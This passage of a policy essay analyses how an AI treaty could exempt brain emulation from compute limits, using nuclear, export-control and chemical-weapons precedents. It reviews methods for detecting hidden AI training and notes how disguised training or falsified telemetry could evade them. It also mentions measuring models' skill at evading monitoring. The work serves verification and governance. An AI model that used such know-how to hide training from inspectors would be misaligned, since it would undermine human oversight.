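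The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has held better than its legal status suggests. It has never entered into force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states and several have refused. Even so, *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) reported that after more than 2,000 detonations, no nuclear-armed state was still testing. The strain since then has come from explosions too small to detect clearly. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) justifies Trump's order partly by alleging that other countries run covert low-yield tests. According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect a kind of hidden test that it suspects China of conducting. It is less clear exactly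 what Trump ordered. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that he gave the order to the Department of War, while the Department of Energy is the one that does the testing, and it constantly does many forms of it.

### Denying other countries the computers

While American laboratories moved to simulation, the US government tried to keep some other countries from doing the same. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists nuclear simulation among the main reasons for controlling exports of fast computers. The rules used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to measure a computer's performance.

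GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, summarises an Energy Department study of how much high-performance computers would help nuclear weapons programmes. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers. China had the most to gain from faster machines, particularly under a test ban. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests of May 1998, which gave them data.

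The table shows the speed above which exports to countries such as China needed a licence. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into tiers, with China, Russia, India and Pakistan in the third.

| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| February 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
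| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002 because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. By 2004 a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992. The 2002 increase reportedly followed Intel's Itanium chip, since a popular type of 32-processor server would have reached 190,000 MTOPS with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) then removed the licence requirement below that level for nearly every country.

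The 2006 rule, which introduced weighted teraflops, set the limit just above what Chinese clusters of ordinary processors could already do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) gives a similar reason for the latest increase, that big servers for banks and hospitals were approaching the old limit. A single H100 is 40 times over the 2006 limit.

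A cap on AI clusters could come under the same pressure. If the MIRI draft's cap of 16 H100-equivalents rose as fast as the computer limits did, it would take between 11 years (at the pace of the 1990s) and 29 years (at the pace since 2006) to reach the 35,000 chips that a learning human emulation needs. But the draft anticipates lowering the cap, not raising it, and if chip progress stopped, ordinary computers would not catch up with the cap.

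The choice of metric also changed with the government's aims. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped MTOPS partly because it counted operations on short numbers, which overstated cheap processors' scientific computing performance by as much as a factor of two. Today's chip metric counts those operations because AI uses them. Officials had also considered adding memory or interconnect bandwidth, which would have been a better measure for brain simulation. They decided against it because these were hard to define and manufacturers would have had to disclose more proprietary data.

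### A computer that one customer may use and another may not

From 1996 to 2000, a university in a country such as China could import a computer of 5,000 MTOPS without a licence, but a weapons laboratory needed one. This distinction between buyers is the closest precedent for a rule that would allow emulation but not AI training on a large cluster of chips.

Exporters had to judge whether a customer was civilian, and this worked badly. Some officials and companies told GAO that the computer industry lacked the information to make that judgment, particularly in China. IBM's East European subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export law after its computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the machines to a new commercial computing centre in the same town, Sarov. A Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute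 in Changsha, and China returned it in November 1997.

American officials visited computers after delivery, but GAO found that these visits established only where a machine was. Energy Department laboratory staff told the auditors that it is easy to conceal what a computer is doing. Experts could find out by examining its internal data, but this was expensive and intrusive. Licences could also require reviews of computer logs, short-notice visits or remote monitoring, but by 1998 Commerce officials said they did none of these. China allowed no visits until 1998, and by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections.

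The government never paid for the kind of monitoring that might have worked, so GAO's findings don't show that monitoring how computers are used is impossible. Under an AI treaty, permanent inspectors at a few hundred large sites would be better placed to do it than an embassy official visiting one computer.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 barred member countries without nuclear weapons from building any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out for them at low cost. Engineers hoped to use these explosions to dig harbours and canals or to free natural gas from rock. The United States carried out 27 peaceful explosions and the Soviet Union more than 100, but no country ever received one under Article V.

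A nuclear device for digging a harbour can also be used as a bomb. India showed this in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but each worried that the other could test a bigger weapon and claim it was digging a canal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a further treaty in 1976 extended the limit to peaceful explosions.

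Peaceful nuclear explosions came up again in the test-ban talks because China wanted to keep the right to conduct them. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, said that a country with so many people and so few resources per head couldn't give up a useful technology forever. He proposed that states apply for permission and accept international on-site monitoring throughout. Iran and Russia offered compromises that would have allowed explosions with no military benefit. According to Johnson, several non-nuclear states at first liked Iran's proposal.

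Campaigners changed their minds about exempting non-military nuclear explosions. To get permission, a state would have to prove that an explosion had no military use, and weapons laboratories could set up design teams to work on the proof. The exemption would have supported the research that the treaty was meant to end. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico came out against it, and by the spring of 1996 China had no supporters left on the issue.

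Canada then found a compromise that China could accept. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but under Article VIII any member may ask a review conference to consider peaceful ones. Allowing them would require consensus at that conference and again at an amendment conference. Johnson thinks the chance of this is too remote to justify any research. China could say that peaceful explosions remained possible, while everyone else could be confident that they would not be approved.

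Like Sha's proposal, an exemption for emulation would probably involve an application, an approval and on-site inspectors. The other negotiators didn't doubt that inspectors could watch a peaceful explosion, but they objected that its designers would learn about weapons even if it were perfectly observed.

### One tonne of nerve agent

The exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has worked much better. The convention bans chemical weapons, but defence laboratories need real nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes, and some of the most dangerous chemicals have medical uses. The drafters put these chemicals in a list, Schedule 1, and let each country keep a small amount.

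Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility, which the country declares and international inspectors visit. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres in total. A country may have one other site for protective work, which can make up to 10 kilograms a year. Each research or medical site has the same limit, and laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare their production.

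One tonne of chemical agent could kill many people but is of little use to an army. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia declared about 40,000. The drafters could therefore set an allowance that met laboratories' needs many times over but was still far too small for a useful arsenal.

The limit seems to have held. There is no public evidence that any country has built an arsenal under cover of the allowance, and in July 2023 inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. The convention has failed in other ways. Investigators from its own inspectorate concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. The one-tonne limit didn't cover Novichok agents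 until they were added to Schedule 1 in 2020, and a limit meant to prevent arsenals wouldn't stop an assassin anyway, because an assassination takes only a tiny amount.

### Why some exemptions lasted, and how emulation compares

| Permitted activity | Easy to tell from the banned one from outside? | Limited in quantity? | Open to inspection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | In place since 1996 |
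| Civilian use of fast computers | No | Only by speed | Location, not use | Separate civilian limit ended in 2000 |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | No | 150 kilotons, for the two superpowers | Proposed | Dropped in 1996 |
| Small stocks of Schedule 1 chemicals | No | One tonne | Yes | In place since 1997 |

Neither of the lasting exemptions, for weapons simulation and for nerve agent used to test masks, has all three features. Weapons simulation has no limit or inspections and needs neither, because the banned nuclear test explosions can be detected without them. Nerve agent for testing masks is chemically identical to the kind used to kill people, so that exemption depends on small quantities and inspections. The 150-kiloton limit on peaceful nuclear explosions didn't help, because a single explosion of that size, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, is already a useful weapons test.

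This pattern rests on only four cases, and politics explains part of it. None of the five main nuclear powers wanted to ban simulation. Only China wanted peaceful explosions allowed, and it settled for a face-saving formula. Emulation so far has no comparably powerful sponsor.

Brain emulation is also harder to separate from the restricted activity than weapons simulation is. A nuclear test ban can ignore computers because it prohibits physical explosions. Limits on AI prohibit certain computations, and an emulation is a computation that runs on the same kind of chip, in the same kind of building, with the same kind of power supply. Inspectors with access to the machine might be able to tell emulation from AI training, but the two would look much the same from outside.

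A small allowance like the one for nerve agent would be enough for animal emulations but not human ones. The nerve agent allowance of one tonne was about 1/28,000 of the American chemical stockpile. The same fraction of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents would be about 1,400 chips, far more than an emulation of a learning mouse needs but at most 4% of what an emulation of a learning human needs. Even 1,400 chips, at half their rated speed, could reach the MIRI draft's ban on training at 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days. The 50,000 chips of a human emulation could reach it in 11 hours, so any allowance large enough for a human emulation would also be large enough for dangerous AI.

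Inspection is the most promising of the three, because 50,000 chips are harder to hide than a flask and inspectors could be present at a declared facility all the time. But GAO's sources thought that going through a computer's internal data would settle how someone was using it, and if the computer is running a brain emulation, that would mean going through a person's memories.

Running an emulation doesn't by itself train an AI model, whereas every peaceful nuclear explosion was also a weapons test. The operator would have to go further, for example by distilling the emulation into a smaller network or putting an emulated researcher to work on AI. Inspectors could watch for distillation. Using an emulated researcher is closer to the problem that worried campaigners in 1996, because the permitted activity would produce the knowledge that the treaty was meant to hold back.

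Supporters of emulation would also be better off getting their exemption into the original text. China accepted a promise that members of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could reconsider peaceful nuclear explosions later, but thirty years on the treaty is still not in force.

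## Telling neural simulation from AI training on a monitored machine

An exemption for brain emulation would work only if inspectors could tell an emulation from an AI training run. Researchers can now recognise AI training on a single GPU from its power draw about 97% of the time, but apparently nobody has tried their methods on a neural simulation.

### What inspectors could observe

Cloud providers already hold some of the evidence for telling neural simulation from AI training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that providers record which chips a customer rents and for how long so they can bill for them. Providers also log power use and traffic between servers for maintenance, and some log how heavily each chip's cores and memory are used. They usually can't look at a customer's code or data.

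Heim and colleagues' simplest test for AI training uses only billing records. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network is probably training a large model. Other signs are steady chip use and little traffic to the outside internet. An emulation that can learn would need roughly 50,000 H100s and a fast network, and it would run continuously, so it would look like AI training on all these measures.

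Inspectors under a treaty could demand more. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues lists on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters for power, heat and network traffic, monitoring built into the chips, and declarations of what each chip is doing. Inspectors could also re-run declared work to check the declarations. Scher and colleagues say research on verification is at an early stage, and think secure built-in monitoring needs another two to five years of development. Experts disagree about this, and the estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

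### How well the methods work

Inspectors can measure power with their own instruments, so they don't have to trust the operator's software. A GPU's power draw depends on what limits its speed. According to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), heavy arithmetic on a chip's matrix units pushes the chip to its power limit, while work that waits for memory or for other chips typically doesn't.

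Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models left out of its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power briefly dips while it updates the model's weights, a step limited by memory speed.

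Some of the non-AI programs do work similar to parts of a spiking simulation, such as reading and writing at random memory locations or multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros. But each ran alone in a loop, whereas a simulator alternates between updating neurons, delivering spikes and exchanging messages. Its power draw might therefore rise and fall in a way that leads the classifier to mislabel it.

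*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that needs no probe. Nvidia chips report their power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and a few other readings, which software can collect once a second without slowing the chip. Across nine types of GPU, a classifier using these readings separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. The other work included Fourier transforms, cryptocurrency mining and simulations of many interacting bodies. The method needs a tamper-resistant way to collect the readings, because an operator could otherwise report false ones. An operator could also use a declared simulation to hide training, and both classifiers did worse on deliberately disguised training.

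The method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) probably suits emulation better. Inspectors record the current a chip draws while it does the declared work, and later raise an alarm whenever the current departs from those recordings, so they don't need examples of forbidden work. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which consisted of running a small language model and idling.

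The recordings used to calibrate the monitor have to cover everything the machine legitimately does. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. A brain behaves very differently when awake, asleep or having a seizure, so a monitor calibrated only on a waking afternoon might raise false alarms all night. Other mistakes in the recordings make the monitor miss training without any warning. Inspectors can check for this by running known training on the chip. A working monitor flagged all of it, while a badly calibrated one flagged 0.17%.

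A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be simpler to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated data, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. The program detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other periodic work can trigger it.

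| Method | Measured accuracy | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | About 95% in earlier studies | Providers already collect the data for other purposes |
| Readings from the chip | 98.2%, with 3.06% of other work flagged | Tested on nine GPU types; needs tamper-resistant collection |
| Current probe with a trained classifier | 97% | Tested on one GPU |
| Current probe with recordings of declared work | At least 99.9% of training windows, one alarm in 8.8 hours | Tested on one GPU |
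| Power meter for a whole site | At least 96%, with 1% false alarms | Tested on simulated data |
| Re-running declared work | No figure | Proposed |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | No figure | Two to five years away, or never |

The 95% figure comes from studies that Heim and colleagues reviewed. They warn that the researchers in those studies mostly ran the test programs themselves on a few types of hardware, so telling workloads apart could be harder in real data centres.

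### Comparing the two workloads

The table compares AI training with the kind of event-driven, point-neuron simulation that CerebroSim ran at human scale.

| Feature | AI training | Spiking simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Dense matrix multiplication, mostly in 8 or 16 bits | Many small updates, mostly in 32 or 64 bits |
| Share of peak speed | About half | 1.1% in CerebroSim |
| Main bottleneck | Arithmetic, with pauses for communication | Memory and messages |
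| Traffic between chips | Large, regular exchanges | Messages averaging 357 bytes, to thousands of destinations |
| Rhythm | About one cycle per second | 1,000 to 10,000 steps per second in real time |
| Planned end | Yes | Not for an emulated person |

The clearest difference is probably that AI training relies on the chip's matrix units, while a simulator hardly needs them. A training run that avoided them would lose most of the chip's speed, since an H100 is about fifteen times slower in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Rahman and Tajdari point out that Nvidia's data-centre software can report how active these units are, although their own classifier didn't use this. General utilisation figures are much less helpful because they overstate how hard a simulator is working.

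Inspectors could also use the MIRI draft's limits on chip speed and precision to have the matrix units switched off. The 50,000 H100s running a human emulation could still train a model in 32-bit arithmetic, but inspectors would have more time to notice. At half their peak speed, the chips would take about a week to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, instead of 11 hours with the matrix units on.

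Packet size is a less reliable clue than the 357-byte average suggests. Feng and colleagues note that network links reach full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so CerebroSim bundles messages heading the same way. An inspector monitoring the cables would therefore see packets larger than that average. The traffic would still be uneven, because some brain regions fire more and have denser connections than others, whereas chips in AI training usually do similar shares of the work.

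The rhythm of a simulation should also help identify it. A real-time emulation with 0.1-millisecond steps repeats its cycle 10,000 times a second. A probe on a single chip should detect this, but a slow meter for the whole site would average it out. Sleep might make an emulation look more like a training run, though. In deep sleep, much of the cortex falls silent and becomes active again roughly once a second. An event-driven simulator has less to compute during the silences, so its power draw might rise and fall at the same rate as a training run's. Nobody knows whether the change would be large enough to trigger the program that Kimpson and colleagues designed.

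More detailed emulations would look less like CerebroSim. Updating five-compartment neurons is regular work that suits a GPU, and on 50,000 H100s it would use about a tenth of the chips' 32-bit capacity. With 500 compartments per neuron, arithmetic would become the bottleneck, and the machine would probably draw high, steady power, as it would when running a physics simulation. But steady power doesn't rule out AI training. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that servers training an image-recognition network drew a flat 5.8 kilowatts each, and compares this with physics simulation.

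### Workloads that blur the line

Fitting a neuron model by gradient descent has the same phases as AI training: a forward run, a backward pass and an update. A classifier that flagged it as training would correctly identify the computation. But fitting a fruit fly model would probably stay far below any FLOP limit, so inspectors would also need to know the run's size and what it was fitting. They could find out by re-running part of it, because the recordings used for fitting are fixed in advance.

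Event-driven simulation code can look more like AI after it is tuned for GPUs. GPUs work best on large batches of identical operations, so programmers group spikes by destination and process them in blocks. Meanwhile, some AI has become less regular. Mixture-of-experts models send each word fragment to only a few parts of the network, so the load varies with the text. An inspector who relied on recordings of a simulator's power draw would probably need new ones after every major software update.

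**Spiking networks trained for AI tasks**, such as image recognition, are harder to distinguish from emulations. They can run on neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2, and once trained, their activity is sparse, much like an emulation's. Inspectors can't tell from power measurements whether a network's synapses came from a scanned brain, but they could pick a few thousand connections at random and look for them in the microscope images. This would work best soon after an emulation starts running, before plasticity has changed many of the connections.

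Distilling an emulation into a smaller network is ordinary AI training and should look like it. The emulation that supplies the training data would look like a simulation throughout, so inspectors would have to track what happens to the recordings of its activity and speech. The spikes of a whole brain, at about 400 gigabytes per simulated second, would show up on a monitor of the site's outgoing traffic. But everything the emulated person said in a year would take up only a few tens of megabytes as text and would be easy to overlook.

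### What the error rates mean in practice

A classifier with a small error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if nearly everyone is honest. Suppose inspectors use the classifier from Rahman and Tajdari to check 100 declared simulations, one of which is actually AI training. They would very likely catch it, since the classifier recognised 98.9% of training. They would also flag about three of the 99 honest operators, so about three out of four alarms would be false. If inspectors treated every 30-second window as a separate check, each honest machine would produce about 88 false flags a day.

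If inspectors monitored each chip separately, one alarm every 8.8 hours per chip would mean about 136,000 alarms a day across 50,000 chips, although that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could reduce the number by combining evidence over time. Kimpson and colleagues did this for their site meter and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. But inspectors couldn't wait a full day to be sure about a machine that could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in 11 hours.

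A false alarm would also do more harm on a machine running an emulation than in an ordinary data centre. Under the MIRI draft's shut-off rule, an AI company would lose some computing time, but an emulated person would be unconscious until the inspectors had finished.

Re-running a sample of the declared work would give inspectors stronger evidence than a classifier. In a whole-brain simulation on 50,000 chips, each chip simulates about 1.7 million neurons. Inspectors could pick a chip at random, save its state, record every spike that arrived in the next minute, and repeat the calculation on a chip of their own. If each chip receives spikes from 6% of the brain's neurons, as in CerebroSim, the record would be about 1.4 terabytes. The program would have to add up spikes in the same order both times, because rounding differences can grow until the results no longer match. Inspectors would still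 need the meters, since a match confirms only that the chip did the declared work.

None of these methods could show what an emulated researcher was working on. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing AI isn't doing dangerous research. Emulations present the same difficulty, because an emulated AI researcher would draw about as much power as an emulated poet. Inspectors could read what the researcher wrote or interview them, as the MIRI draft proposes for human researchers.

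### The privacy of an emulated person

Rahman and Tajdari describe chip readings as privacy-preserving because they measure physical effects such as power and temperature without accessing a model's weights or data. But readings from an emulation may not preserve privacy. In an event-driven simulation, a chip's workload depends on how many spikes arrive, so the readings might amount to a permanent, crude brain scan. If neighbouring neurons share a chip, readings from 50,000 chips would give one value per second for every 1.7 million neurons, about half the detail of the fMRI scans behind the Digital Brain. Researchers can already use fMRI to guess some of what a person is seeing or hearing.

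Ordinary AI systems leak information in a similar way. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered a neural network's design and weights from physical signals, or reconstructed users' text from how a mixture-of-experts model routed it.

Coarser measurements could protect an emulated person's privacy with little loss of accuracy. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate from about 10 million readings per second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. A single meter for the whole site would reveal much less than one on each chip. It might show when the person was asleep, but not which parts of the brain were active.

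Access to the machine's memory would be far more intrusive. Nobody can yet read a person's memories from a list of synapses, but anyone with a complete copy of an emulation and enough chips could run it and ask it questions. The MIRI draft says verification should give inspectors only the information they need, and it allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Its safeguards for training data cover health records and trade secrets. These rules mainly protect governments, companies and the people in their records. An emulated person might also need protection from their own operator, who might willingly hand over a copy.

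The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a partial solution called confidential computing, which the most recent chips already support. The operator and the inspectors agree on a program whose code both can review. The program runs on data that stay hidden from the inspectors and releases only the final answer. Inspectors could use it to check that an emulation's synapses match the original scan without seeing any of them. The Board warns that confidential computing probably isn't secure against every government's capabilities, which matters because governments would be doing the inspecting. The Board also suggests neutral data centres that rival governments build and guard together. An emulation could run in one, but the emulated person would then depend on several governments to keep the machine switched on.

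## Writing an exemption for emulation compute

Inspectors can enforce an exemption for emulation only if drafters have settled which emulations it covers, and the main proposals don't settle this. The MIRI draft's articles on training, chips and research don't mention emulation, and neither do the example rules in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*. Gwern's essay discusses controlling chip factories as a way to delay emulation. An exemption would therefore need new text, which could be written in several ways.

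### Narrowing the definition of training

The smallest amendment would add one sentence to the definition of a training run, excluding the changes that a plasticity rule makes while an emulation runs. A learning emulation could then run for decades without using any training allowance, and nobody would have to file an application. The cluster cap would still apply, so a human emulation would still need a declared facility.

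The sentence would also open a large loophole, because a plasticity rule is a way of adjusting weights. An AI developer could design one that raises a network's test scores and call it biological. Scher and colleagues kept their definition broad so that researchers couldn't avoid it by changing methods.

Drafters could define training by its purpose instead. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons similarly bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues find that wording too weak for their treaty because it doesn't stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident, and they think accidentally creating superintelligence could be fatal. A purpose test would protect a sincere emulation laboratory even if it accidentally created something dangerous.

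### Licensing facilities

A licence would permit a particular emulation to run in a particular building. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues comes close, since it allows large clusters in declared facilities. It would also let the United States and China place auditors inside projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, and an emulation laboratory fits that description fairly well. A licence can set conditions that a definition can't, such as a maximum number of copies, and the regulator can withdraw it.

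Withdrawing a licence is awkward when the licensed activity is running a person. The draft also gives each member of its governing council a veto over the technical body, so emulations in China would depend on the goodwill of the US government, and vice versa. Licensed hardware could still be used to train AI. The 50,000 chips that run a learning human emulation could take only 11 hours to reach the level of training compute that the draft bans.

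### A separate quota

A compute quota works well for animal emulations. An event-driven mouse emulation that learns needs roughly 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 10^22 FLOP a year, so a country with a quota of 10^23 FLOP a year could run ten of them continuously. If someone diverted a full year's quota to AI training, they would have a tenth of the compute needed to reach the banned level.

The same approach fails for humans, because a single human emulation that learns, running at 10^18 FLOP/s, uses about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough to train DeepSeek's V3 model ten times.

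### A threshold for one field

President Biden's 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Legislators could likewise create a category for models built from brain scans and give it its own threshold.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, so nobody had a reason to pass off a language model as a model of DNA. Emulation would need a higher threshold than the general one, and every AI developer near the general limit would want to qualify for it. The threshold is also hard to set because an emulation's total FLOP grows with the length of its life. A threshold high enough for an 80-year life at 10^18 FLOP/s would let an AI developer who wrongly qualified use 25 times as much compute as the 2023 order allowed without reporting.

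Governments that fear emulation might follow the precedent more literally and set a stricter threshold for brain models. A learning human emulation would cross a threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 28 hours.

### Limiting capability instead of compute

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of measure in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that AI developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Testers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each correct next word fragment. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gives the correct fragment a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

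Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company promise not to cross agreed limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

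If governments replaced compute limits with a rule like this, most of the problems for emulation would disappear, because biological detail, memory and running time would no longer matter. A mouse emulation would have no score, and an emulation of an ordinary person should fall well short of any limit aimed at the best AI, because a person has read far less than a large language model and probably predicts text less well.

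But the measure is poorly suited to brains. People don't assign a probability to every possible next word, so testers would have to infer the probabilities from guesses or bets, and an emulated person could deliberately score badly.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but pointed out that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker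 model first.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that limiting pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning, where he sees more risk of models going astray. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the measure, but notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores are hard to compare because they depend on how each company splits text into fragments and on the data it uses.

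Kaplan's first point is even more serious for emulations, because everything an emulation learns comes after the scan and there is no pretraining to measure. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last matters most for emulated researchers, because a thousand of them, each no cleverer than the original, would pass any test of individual ability but could still speed up AI research a great deal.

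Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will do before its developers train it. An emulation's abilities are easier to predict, because the best guide to them is the person it was copied from. A capability limit would therefore work well for one faithful copy running at normal speed, but poorly for many fast copies.

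### What the drafts already allow

The MIRI draft's carve-outs can cover self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety testing, and anything else that the Director-General, who heads the technical body, judges to be safe. A carve-out can let a training run exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. A mouse emulation for studying epilepsy might count as medical technology. The Director-General would have to judge a human emulation safe, and the United States or China could still veto the carve-out. The named examples are mostly narrow systems, whereas a human mind is highly general.

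The draft also restricts training runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved AI methods. A human emulation that learns would reach that level in under three hours, and its plasticity rule would probably not be on the list. The technical body could add the rule, but approval applies to methods rather than projects, so developers of brain-inspired AI could then use the same rule in their own approved runs.

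Permission to run an emulation would be of little use if it were illegal to build one, and Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as compute. They would allow work on specific applications, including scientific discovery, unless it advances general cognitive abilities. They divide restricted research into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. If inaction seemed dangerous, the Director-General could immediately add connectomics and brain-inspired AI to the restricted fields, but the council would have to approve the change within thirty days.

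Aguirre's proposal is more lenient toward emulated animals. Its strict liability rules have safe harbours for AI that is weak, narrow or passive, which would probably cover an emulated fly or mouse. It sorts other systems into tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and an emulated human expert would rank high on all three. The operator would need prior government approval of a safety plan, a guarantee that the risk is limited, and a kill switch that nobody can remove. That switch would let someone else shut down the emulated person.

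### A sample clause

The clause below would fit into the MIRI draft. It narrows the definition of training for scanned brains only, and adds a licence for human ones.

> 1. Changes that a brain model makes to its own synapses while it runs are not training if all its neurons and original connections come from a scan of one animal or person, and if the technical body accepts its plasticity rule as one measured in that species. Fitting the model to data is training.
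> 2. The operator must run the model in a declared facility if it needs more than 16 H100-equivalents.
> 3. The operator may not train another AI on the model's activity or output, or use the model for restricted research.
> 4. A model of a human brain also needs a licence, which fixes the facility, the number of copies and the maximum speed. If the licence ends, the operator must pause the model and preserve its state.
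> 5. Governments may monitor research towards such models but may not ban it.
> 6. After ten years, no new model may start under this clause unless the parties renew it.

The table assumes that an emulation's own learning counts as training under the existing draft, which is the likelier reading.

| Case | MIRI draft alone | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen mouse brain | Legal, and unsupervised on up to 16 H100s | Same |
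| Human emulation that learns | Banned after 11.6 days without a carve-out | Legal with a licence |
| Fly model fitted by gradient descent | Legal without approval | Same |
| Distilled copy of an emulation | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, banned above 10^24 | The emulation's operator may not make one |
| AI labelled "brain-inspired" | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, banned above 10^24 | Same |

A mouse emulation with fixed synapses doesn't need the exemption. One that learns might not qualify for it, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. If the Fugaku model of mouse cortex were given plasticity, its learning would count as training, and at the speed the model reached on Fugaku, running it would require approval after 16 days.

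**The human emulation** gains the most, because the emulated person could keep learning for as long as the licence lasted. Compliance would get harder to check over time, because after a few years many synapses would no longer match the scan, and inspectors would have to re-run samples of the simulation to see whether only the approved rule was changing them. Paragraph 3 also has gaps. It binds only the operator, so any AI company can train on a novel that an emulated person publishes. An emulated AI researcher will also think about AI, whatever work the operator assigns.

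**The fly model** is the reason paragraph 1 treats fitting as training. Fitting it takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, far below any threshold, so it doesn't need an exemption. Exempting fitting would also be dangerous at larger scales, because a developer could take a scanned brain's wiring and adjust trillions of connections until the network did something useful, which is AI training with an unusual starting point. Paragraph 5 of the clause does help the fly model's builders, since a better method for fitting spiking networks could otherwise look like restricted research on AI training.

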